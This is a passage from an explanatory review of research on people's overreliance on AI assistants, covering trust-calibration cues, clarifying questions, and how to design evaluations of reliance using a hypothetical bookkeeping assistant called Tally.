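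The team concludes that forcing mainly helps people who already enjoy thinking, and might widen the gap between users. The evidence for this is mixed. When the AI was wrong, correct choices of ingredient rose by 21 percentage points among people who enjoy thinking and by 17 among the others, and both increases were significant. The groups differed more clearly on the complete task, which included choosing the best replacement. Correct answers rose from 2 to 11 percent in the first group and from 3 to 6 percent in the second. The first group also came to trust and like the system less, while the second group's ratings barely changed.

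In some experiments on reliance, such as those by Schemmer and colleagues and by Bo and colleagues, people give their own answer before seeing the advice. This is one of the three forcing designs, so these experiments may underestimate how often people accept wrong answers when they go straight to the assistant.

### Prompts that appear only when trust seems too high

A prompt that interrupts every answer wastes time when the answer is right, and people may stop noticing it. Researchers studying robots and automation have tried showing prompts only when a person seems to trust the machine too much or too little.

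Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, had 116 people use a simulated drone to look for potholes. Participants could use the drone's automatic inspection, whose reliability could change with the weather. The system monitored their choices for signs of poorly calibrated trust and gave one of four types of cue to make them reconsider.

A reliability indicator that was always on screen did not change participants' overreliance, but an additional cue did (Fukuchi and Yamada, 2023, *Selectively Providing Reliance Calibration Cues With Reliance Prediction*). *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* reports that such cues also improved performance, and *Trust Calibration and Trust Respect* (2021) reports that verbal cues worked better than sounds or visual signals.

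The drone study's method infers trust from how often people wrongly give a task to the machine or keep it for themselves. Fukuchi and Yamada object that this ignores which tasks the person has seen the machine fail at. They instead trained a model to predict how likely a person is to hand over the next task, with and without a cue. The system compares each prediction with the AI's chance of success:

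gap = |predicted chance of handing over the task − AI's chance of success|

It shows the cue if this would reduce the gap between how likely the user is to rely on an answer and how likely the answer is to be right by more than a chosen amount. Suppose Tally has a 60 percent chance of getting a deadline right, and Rosa is 90 percent likely to rely on it without a cue but 65 percent likely with one. Showing the cue would reduce the gap from 30 points to 5, so the cue appears. The cue doesn't appear for an invoice total, where Tally is right 99 percent of the time and Rosa would almost certainly rely on it anyway.

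In one study, 52 people had to read distorted letters in 60 images. For each image, they chose whether to read it themselves or leave it to an AI, and they sometimes saw a cue showing the AI's confidence. When the cues appeared at random, people made worse choices as the number of cues fell. When the system chose the timing, fewer cues made little difference (p = 0.007 for the difference between the two patterns). The result is promising, but the random group came from an earlier round of data collection, and 39 of the 91 recruits for the new round failed a comprehension test. The study also scored choices with a single measure that falls with both overreliance and underreliance, so it doesn't show how much useful reliance was lost.

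Matching reliance to accuracy is also a questionable aim. If Tally has a 60 percent chance of being right and Rosa has a 50 percent chance, she should follow it every time, not 60 percent of the time. A better trigger would compare the assistant's chance of success with the user's.

*CRiDiT* (2026) adapts the approach to language models. It estimates the user's trust and the system's trustworthiness, then subtracts trustworthiness from trust. If the difference passes a threshold in either direction, it shows the user a warning and sends the model an instruction. The method depends on accurate estimates of both, but easily monitored behaviour, such as pasting without editing, is an ambiguous sign of trust.

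### Clarifying questions

Some assistants now ask users a question or two before they answer. If Tally asked whether the firm files monthly or quarterly, it could give a more suitable deadline. Zheng and colleagues found that such questions made people examine the answer less, although Tally's question might still make Rosa think.

In the main experiment, 180 people used a chatbot for three everyday decisions, such as choosing earbuds or an apartment. Each decision came with three firm requirements. Half of the participants first answered two questions about their preferences, and the chatbot's recommendations followed their answers. Everyone received one recommendation that met all the requirements and two that each broke one. Participants could accept a recommendation unchanged or ask for changes.

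| | No questions | Clarifying questions |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a correct recommendation unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a flawed recommendation unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Average time spent reading the recommendation | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |

The first two differences were both significant and nearly the same size, so the questions increased acceptance without helping people tell good recommendations from bad ones. Accepting more correct recommendations is a benefit, partly because people had fewer preferences left to ask about. But people also felt less need to double-check, a problem that a questionnaire about trust alone would not have shown, because their trust in the assistant did not change significantly.

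The questions seemed to reassure people most about the subjects they covered. In one scenario, the chatbot asked whether the user wanted to install a smart lock themselves. It then recommended a lock they could install, but that would take two weeks to arrive when it had to be in place within one. People accepted 60 percent of recommendations when the error was in a part that a question had covered, compared with 43 percent when it was elsewhere. The parts covered by questions also followed the user's stated preferences, so the experiment can't show whether people were reassured by the question or by getting what they had asked for.

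Participants left the faulty paragraph unchanged in 24 percent of the cases where they later said they had noticed the specific problem.

In ordinary use, clarifying questions should also prevent some errors, but the experiment kept the number of errors the same in both groups. If people accept 52 percent of flawed answers after questions and 39 percent without them, the questions must prevent at least a quarter of the flawed answers to keep the number accepted from rising. A developer can check whether they do by counting errors with and without the questions.

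A question that comes after the answer might have the opposite effect. Zheng and colleagues suggest, but did not test, asking users to compare the recommendation with their requirements. They cite a 2023 experiment in which an AI that phrased its explanations as questions helped people recognise flawed claims. For Tally, the question could be "Does this date match the one on your last filing notice?" and appear only with deadlines.

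## Designing an evaluation of a language-model assistant

Suppose Tally's maker wants to know whether bookkeepers expect too much of it, and whether a new interface would correct their expectations. To answer both questions, an evaluation has to measure what bookkeepers expect, how often Tally is right, and what bookkeepers do with its answers, all on the same tasks.

### Choosing tasks and users, and measuring accuracy

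The tasks should reflect what people ask in practice. The maker could draw a random sample of past questions, remove anything that identifies a client, and sort the questions by kind. Tally's average accuracy depends on this mix. It is 80 percent if users ask about its three tasks equally often, but about 90 percent if 60 percent of questions concern invoice totals, 30 percent tax rules and 10 percent deadlines. In the second case, Rosa's expectation of 80 percent is about ten points too low for her ordinary work, but still 20 points too high for deadlines.

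Participants should resemble the people who will use the assistant. For Tally, that means bookkeepers, including some who have never tried it and some who gave up on it. Volunteers who have never filed a tax return would miss errors that a bookkeeper would catch.

To measure Tally's accuracy, experts write down the correct answers before seeing Tally's, and researchers then ask the current version the same questions. If it answers 60 percent of 200 deadline questions correctly, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points. The researchers should ask each question more than once, because answers vary between attempts. They should also record which version they tested, because an update can make the figures obsolete.

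### Recording expectations, reliance and checking

A session for one participant could go as follows.

| Stage | What the participant does | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Before use | Estimates how many of 100 answers of each kind Tally will get right | Expectations from reputation and past use |
| During use | Consults Tally, looks up anything they like and gives a final answer | Reliance and checking |
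| During use, on some questions | Answers alone first, or states the chance that Tally's answer is right | Changes of mind, and confidence in single answers |
| After use | Repeats the first estimates | How experience changed expectations |

Researchers can compare the estimates directly with Tally's accuracy, and calculate ECE and AUC from the confidence ratings.

Each of these questions can change what people do next. To test for this, researchers should ask only a random half of the participants the first set of questions, then compare how often the two halves follow Tally. For the same reason, they can ask for first answers on only a random half of the questions.

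Blanchard and colleagues recommend recording attempted checks separately from successful ones. If Rosa opened the tax authority's page but misread it, a log of her clicks would still record a check.

More checking is not always better. In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) studied how language models decide whether to test an unreliable partner. In one scenario, a test costs 0.30 and lowers the expected later loss by only 0.046, so the best choice is to skip it. Six of the seven models bought it anyway. Across 32 scenarios where no test was worth its price, the models bought 108 tests in total, 61 of which would have had no expected benefit even if they were free.

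Researchers could score people in the same way. Tally gets one invoice total in 100 wrong. If an error costs $20 and a check costs $5, checking a total saves Rosa an average of 20 cents in errors, for a net loss of $4.80. An evaluation that counted every check as a success would wrongly score these checks as good decisions.

### Comparing interfaces and reporting both kinds of error

To compare two interfaces, researchers randomly assign each participant to one of them for the whole session and show both groups the same answers. Switching interfaces between answers would make the comparison less reliable, because one interface could affect how people respond to the other. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people who saw doubt expressed in some answers seemed to become more careful with the others. A third group should work without the assistant to show whether it helps.

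The results have to include both the advice people wrongly followed and the advice they wrongly rejected. In the earlier example, a warning lowered the share of good advice that Rosa followed from 80 to 60 percent, and the share of bad advice from 60 to 40 percent. Whether such a warning helps depends on how often the assistant is right. On yes-or-no questions, people decide correctly when they follow good advice or reject bad advice:

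correct decisions = g × F + (1 − g) × (1 − B)

Here g is the share of advice that is good, F is the share of good advice that people follow, and B is the share of bad advice that they follow.

| Good advice in 100 | Correct decisions without the warning | Correct decisions with the warning |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 52 | 60 |
| 50 | 60 | 60 |
| 90 | 76 | 60 |
| 98 | 79 | 60 |

The warning lowers the rates at which people follow good and bad advice by 20 points each, so it helps only if most of the advice is bad. An experiment in which half the advice is bad, a common design, would show no overall effect.

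With a more accurate assistant, the warning could still be worthwhile if following bad advice does much more harm than rejecting good advice. If 90 of 100 pieces of advice are good, the warning stops people from following two bad ones and makes them reject 18 more good ones. It is then worthwhile only if following a bad one does more than nine times as much harm as rejecting a good one. If 98 are good, following a bad one must do more than 49 times as much harm. That might be true of advice about a drug dose, but probably not of advice about an expense category, where Rosa loses a few minutes by rejecting Tally's answer.

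If researchers publish both rates and the assistant's accuracy for each kind of task, readers can redo this calculation for a different assistant or different costs. Researchers should report participants' expectations for each kind of task too. Because overestimates and underestimates cancel out in an average, the report should also give the share of participants whose estimates were more than, say, ten points too high or too low.

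### Planted and natural errors

The most realistic evaluation would show people whatever the current model produces, but a good model makes few errors to study. If it is wrong 2 percent of the time and 100 participants each see 40 answers, they will see about 80 errors in 4,000 answers, and about 45 participants will see none.

Eighty errors are too few for most comparisons. Researchers need about 97 errors in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that a new interface lowers the share of errors people follow from 60 to 40 percent. That takes about 240 participants at 40 answers each. Detecting a fall from 60 to 50 percent takes nearly 1,000 participants. Both figures assume that responses to different errors are independent. If everyone saw the same 40 questions, hundreds of responses might concern a single mistake, and the result could depend on how obvious that mistake was.

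Planting errors ensures there are enough to study, but they may differ from the errors the model makes on its own. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their planted errors don't fully capture natural ones. They kept the wording fluent and consistent with the rest of the answer, and used pilot tests to confirm that the errors didn't look blatantly false. They also defend having the assistant stand by its errors, arguing that even advanced models often stick to a wrong first answer. But evaluators of a particular assistant can measure how often it backs down, and should have it back down at the same rate when the errors are planted.

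A compromise is to collect the model's own mistakes and show them more often than they occur. Researchers could run the model on several thousand questions, have experts find the wrong answers, and give each participant two of these among 38 correct ones. A hundred participants would then see 200 genuine errors in total, at a rate of 5 percent instead of the usual 2. If half the answers were wrong, participants might notice and become more suspicious than in ordinary use. The rates at which they followed good and bad advice would then not apply to the real assistant, even after adjusting for its accuracy.

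None of this is necessary where the assistant fails often. Ten ordinary deadline questions would give each of Tally's users about four natural errors.

### When assisted users do worse than the model alone

Blanchard and colleagues describe only one of the 18 studies they reviewed as using naturalistic errors. In this randomised trial, by Bean and colleagues, 1,298 members of the public worked through medical scenarios from a set of ten. They tried to identify relevant conditions and choose an appropriate next step, using GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or their usual resources. The figures below come from Blanchard and colleagues.

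| | Identified relevant conditions | Chose an appropriate next step |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People with a model did no better than the control group, and *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT* (2024) reports that they did worse at identifying conditions. The paper also describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which access to a language model did not significantly improve the diagnostic reasoning of 50 physicians, although the model did well alone.

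These results are strong evidence that a model's own test score poorly predicts how well people will do with it. By themselves, they don't show that people overestimated the models' competence. The same account reports that users and models exchanged incomplete information, and that users had difficulty using the models' suggestions. If someone leaves out a symptom, the model may give a worse answer than it would to the full scenario, and someone who ignores a correct suggestion is relying on the model too little.

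Very different patterns could produce the same score. Suppose people name the right condition in 34 of 100 cases. The model may have suggested it in only those 34, and people accepted every suggestion, right or wrong. Or the model may have suggested it in 68 cases, and people accepted half of those correct suggestions. Only the first pattern looks like overreliance, and researchers would still have to ask people what they expected of the model to find out whether they overestimated it.

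The trial also complicates the measurement of accuracy. Rosa might expect 90 percent of Tally's answers to be right. If Tally gets 95 percent right when researchers supply every relevant fact but 60 percent right in her own conversations, she underestimates its accuracy by 5 points on the first measure and overestimates it by 30 on the second. The second measure is the one that matters for her decisions. An evaluation should therefore have experts grade the answers participants receive, as well as the answers to the researchers' own prompts.

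### How context changes reliance

An interface can affect reliance without changing the answers. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Rel-A.I.*, measured this with a trivia game. Players saw a question and the beginning of an AI agent's reply, such as "I'm certain it's", but not the answer. They could rely on the agent or say that they would look the answer up later. They gained points if they relied on the agent and it was right, lost points if they relied on it and it was wrong, and scored zero for choosing to look it up. The points did not affect players' pay. Each of three experiments had 50 players.

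In one experiment, players played with a confident agent, which mixed moderately sure phrases with very sure ones, and an unconfident agent, which mixed the same moderate phrases with doubtful ones. They relied on the moderate phrases about 5 percentage points more often when the unconfident agent used them (54 compared with 49 percent in the paper's text, 57.4 compared with 52.4 percent in a table). Yet they rated the unconfident agent as less competent (2.45 out of 5, compared with 3.35), and far fewer wanted to play with it again. A developer who measured only overall ratings would have wrongly concluded that players relied less on the moderate phrases when the unconfident agent used them.

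Players also relied on equally confident replies more often for mathematics than for law. The researchers suggest that people may still think of computers as good at calculation. Greetings such as "I'm happy to help!" made an agent seem considerably warmer but had a much smaller effect on reliance, raising it by less than 2 points on average.

Zhou and colleagues also report that reliance differed by 30 percent between players who rated the greeting agent more competent and those who rated it less competent. This is a correlation between players' ratings and their choices, so it doesn't show that raising perceived competence would raise reliance by that much.

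The game is a quick way to compare phrases and settings before release. But players never see an answer, so the game can't test whether they would recognise a wrong one. A rise in reliance could also be an improvement if the agent was usually right.

### Simulated users

Repeating such studies for every new model is slow and expensive, so developers increasingly use language models to simulate users. Wang and Hu (2026), in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, tested whether simulated players would reproduce the results of the trivia game across five subjects and three levels of stated certainty. Mistral Small matched people's rates most closely. For that model, they calculated the probability of choosing to rely rather than look the answer up.

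| Subject and wording | People relied | Mistral Small relied |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, very sure | 90.1% | 43.2% |
| Mathematics, moderately sure | 58.5% | 35.0% |
| Mathematics, unsure | 14.6% | 13.5% |
| Law, very sure | 83.3% | 33.4% |
| Law, moderately sure | 49.6% | 23.7% |
| Law, unsure | 7.3% | 7.3% |

Across all 15 combinations, Mistral Small's rates were off by 22.5 points on average, and its differences between subjects were off by 8.3. Assuming that the subject made no difference would have been off by only 4.6, and Wang and Hu estimate that two groups of 50 people would differ by about 3.5. Simulated users might be useful despite inaccurate rates if they got the differences between conditions right, since a developer mostly wants to know which of two designs leads to more reliance.

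One very small model chose to look up every answer. Its rates were off by 50 points, yet it matched the differences between subjects better than Mistral Small did because it showed no differences. Tests of simulated users therefore have to examine both the rates and the differences. Giving the simulated players personalities brought one model's rates closer to people's but made its differences between subjects less accurate.

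Wang and Hu tested only open models with up to 72 billion parameters and had to guess which question went with which wording in the original game. A current frontier model might do better, but studies of simulated users in other settings give reasons to check. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people who used AI agents to complete tasks. The simulated users were too cooperative and showed too little frustration or ambiguity, so the agents succeeded more often with them than with people. The simulated users also gave more positive feedback than people did.

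*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the user. Compared with human users in four countries, simulated users made agents look worse on hard tasks and better on moderately difficult ones. Simulated users were least accurate as substitutes for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English.

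The best evidence for simulated users comes from *SimulatorArena* (2025), which used 909 conversations about mathematics tutoring and document writing. When the simulators had profiles of users' backgrounds and writing styles, their ratings of assistants had a rank correlation of 0.7 with people's ratings. Such ratings could help a developer decide which assistants to test with people first. But a simulator can rank assistants much as people do without making the same mistakes, and if it spots an error that a real user would miss, it gives the developer false reassurance. Simulated users are better suited to finding faults in the software and instructions before participants arrive.

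### What developers report

AI developers publish a system card with most major models, describing tests of the model's abilities and safety. Recent cards report on emotional reliance, which is a different problem from overestimating what a model can do. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduced a test in which another language model grades whether the model's replies break OpenAI's rules on unhealthy dependence on or attachment to ChatGPT. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 System Card* made the test part of the safety review before release.

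OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes emotional reliance among its tests for users under 18, and reports that Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol. The test cases are deliberately difficult, so OpenAI warns against reading the scores as estimates of how often problems occur. The test could help protect teenagers, but it measures what the model writes, not what users believe or do. A user with no emotional attachment to the assistant can still act on a wrong tax deadline it gives.

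Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has sections on factual hallucinations and health care but none headed overreliance. It reports that, on factual questions answered from memory, Mythos 5.1 declined to answer less often than its predecessor, and so gave more right answers and more wrong ones. The net score was about the same.

Two models can have similar scores even though one gives users many more errors to catch. Suppose one model answers 80 of 100 questions, 70 correctly and 10 wrongly, and its successor answers 96, 78 correctly and 18 wrongly. If the score is the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones, both models score 60, but the second gives users almost twice as many wrong answers. Whether a user of the second model is worse off depends on how many of the 18 wrong answers they accept, which only a study with people can show.

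The same card reports a test of whether the model could run an influence campaign. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive, partly because the targets were simulated rather than human.

### Long conversations and tasks without a correct answer

The procedure so far assumes that an answer is right or wrong and that people either follow it or don't. Much of what people do with assistants doesn't fit these assumptions. For example, Rosa might spend 20 minutes with Tally on a letter asking a client to pay an overdue bill. Ibrahim and colleagues propose three changes to how researchers measure reliance in such cases.

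One way to evaluate an assistant is to measure how much of its work ends up in the user's, by following its suggestions from turn to turn and comparing texts. Researchers could use the normalised edit distance, which is the number of characters someone would have to add, delete or replace to turn one text into the other, divided by the length of the longer text. A small distance between the assistant's draft and the user's final version means that the user kept most of the draft.

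The amount of text a user keeps is a poor measure of whether they kept the errors. If Tally writes "The return is due on the 30th" and Rosa changes the 3 to a 2, she fixes the only mistake by replacing one of 29 characters, an edit distance of 0.03. If she rewrites the sentence as "You must file by the 30th", the distance is much larger but the mistake remains. Ibrahim and colleagues also suggest recording which parts of an answer a user accepts, which would show whether Rosa kept the wrong date.

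A second proposal is to judge reliance by its outcome when there is no correct answer. Relying on the assistant is appropriate if the user gets the result they wanted, and overreliance if they don't. Underreliance is when the user fails without the assistant and only relying on it would have worked. For advice and plans, researchers may have to wait days or weeks to learn the outcome.

This definition has the weakness that Fok and Weld identified in other outcome-based definitions. If the client is bankrupt, no letter will get the bill paid, and Rosa would count as overreliant however good Tally's draft was. Researchers can't observe what would have happened if Rosa had written without Tally, but they can compare groups. Suppose 200 bookkeepers, half of them using Tally, each estimate their chance of being paid within a month and then write to a client.

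| | Average expected chance of payment | Share paid |
|---|---|---|
| Without Tally | 60% | 45% |
| With Tally | 80% | 55% |

In this invented result, Tally raised the share of bills paid by 10 points and the share the bookkeepers expected to see paid by 20. They overestimated by 15 points without Tally and by 25 with it. This method can also measure overestimates on tasks with no correct answer, as long as people can say in advance what would count as success. It works less well for advice about a relationship or a career, where the conversation may change what the person wants.

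The third proposal is to measure other things alongside reliance, such as how confident users are in their final answer and how much they learn. For personal advice, Ibrahim and colleagues suggest surveys of mood, stress and satisfaction with the decision. These surveys can reveal harm that no measure of accuracy would detect, but they can't replace the other measures because a user may be content with bad advice.

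### Better models and harder errors

Ibrahim and colleagues argue that measurement becomes more important as models make fewer mistakes, because better models give more convincing answers, which makes the remaining errors harder to detect. They don't test this claim.

Part of the disagreement comes from two meanings of "more overreliance". Suppose an update raises Tally's accuracy on deadlines from 60 to 95 percent. Before the update, Rosa checks all 100 deadlines at $5 each, or $500, and catches all 40 errors. Afterwards, she sensibly stops checking because Tally's accuracy is above her threshold of 75 percent. She accepts all five errors, which cost her $20 each, or $100. The share of wrong answers she follows has risen from zero to 100 percent, but she is $400 better off.

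Even if a model's errors become harder to spot, users will accept fewer of them in total if the number of errors falls enough. For example, users might accept half of an older model's errors, while a newer model makes only a fifth as many on the same questions. Even if users accept all of the newer model's errors, they will accept fewer than before.

But people who see an assistant do well may use it for more tasks, including tasks where mistakes cost more. If an error on a deadline cost $200, Rosa's threshold would be 97.5 percent, so she should keep checking. If she overestimated Tally's accuracy by only 4 points, at 99 percent, and stopped checking, the five errors would cost her $1,000, twice as much as checking everything.

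There is little evidence on which effect is larger. Ibrahim and colleagues used three language models to label 1,339 reports in a database of AI incidents. Incidents involving overreliance became more numerous as AI spread, but remained a steady share of the total. The reports cover many kinds of AI, and their number depends on how many people use it and how many report problems, so they can't show whether a user is more likely to be misled by any given answer. *Humanity's First Exam* suggests that some of the best models' remaining errors would look absurd to a person, though its questions were selected partly for that reason.

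A direct test would collect natural errors from an older and a newer model on the same kinds of task, and mix each set with correct answers in the same proportion. If people accepted more of the newer model's errors, those errors would be harder to detect. With unequal proportions, people might accept more of the newer model's errors simply because they had learned that it was usually right.
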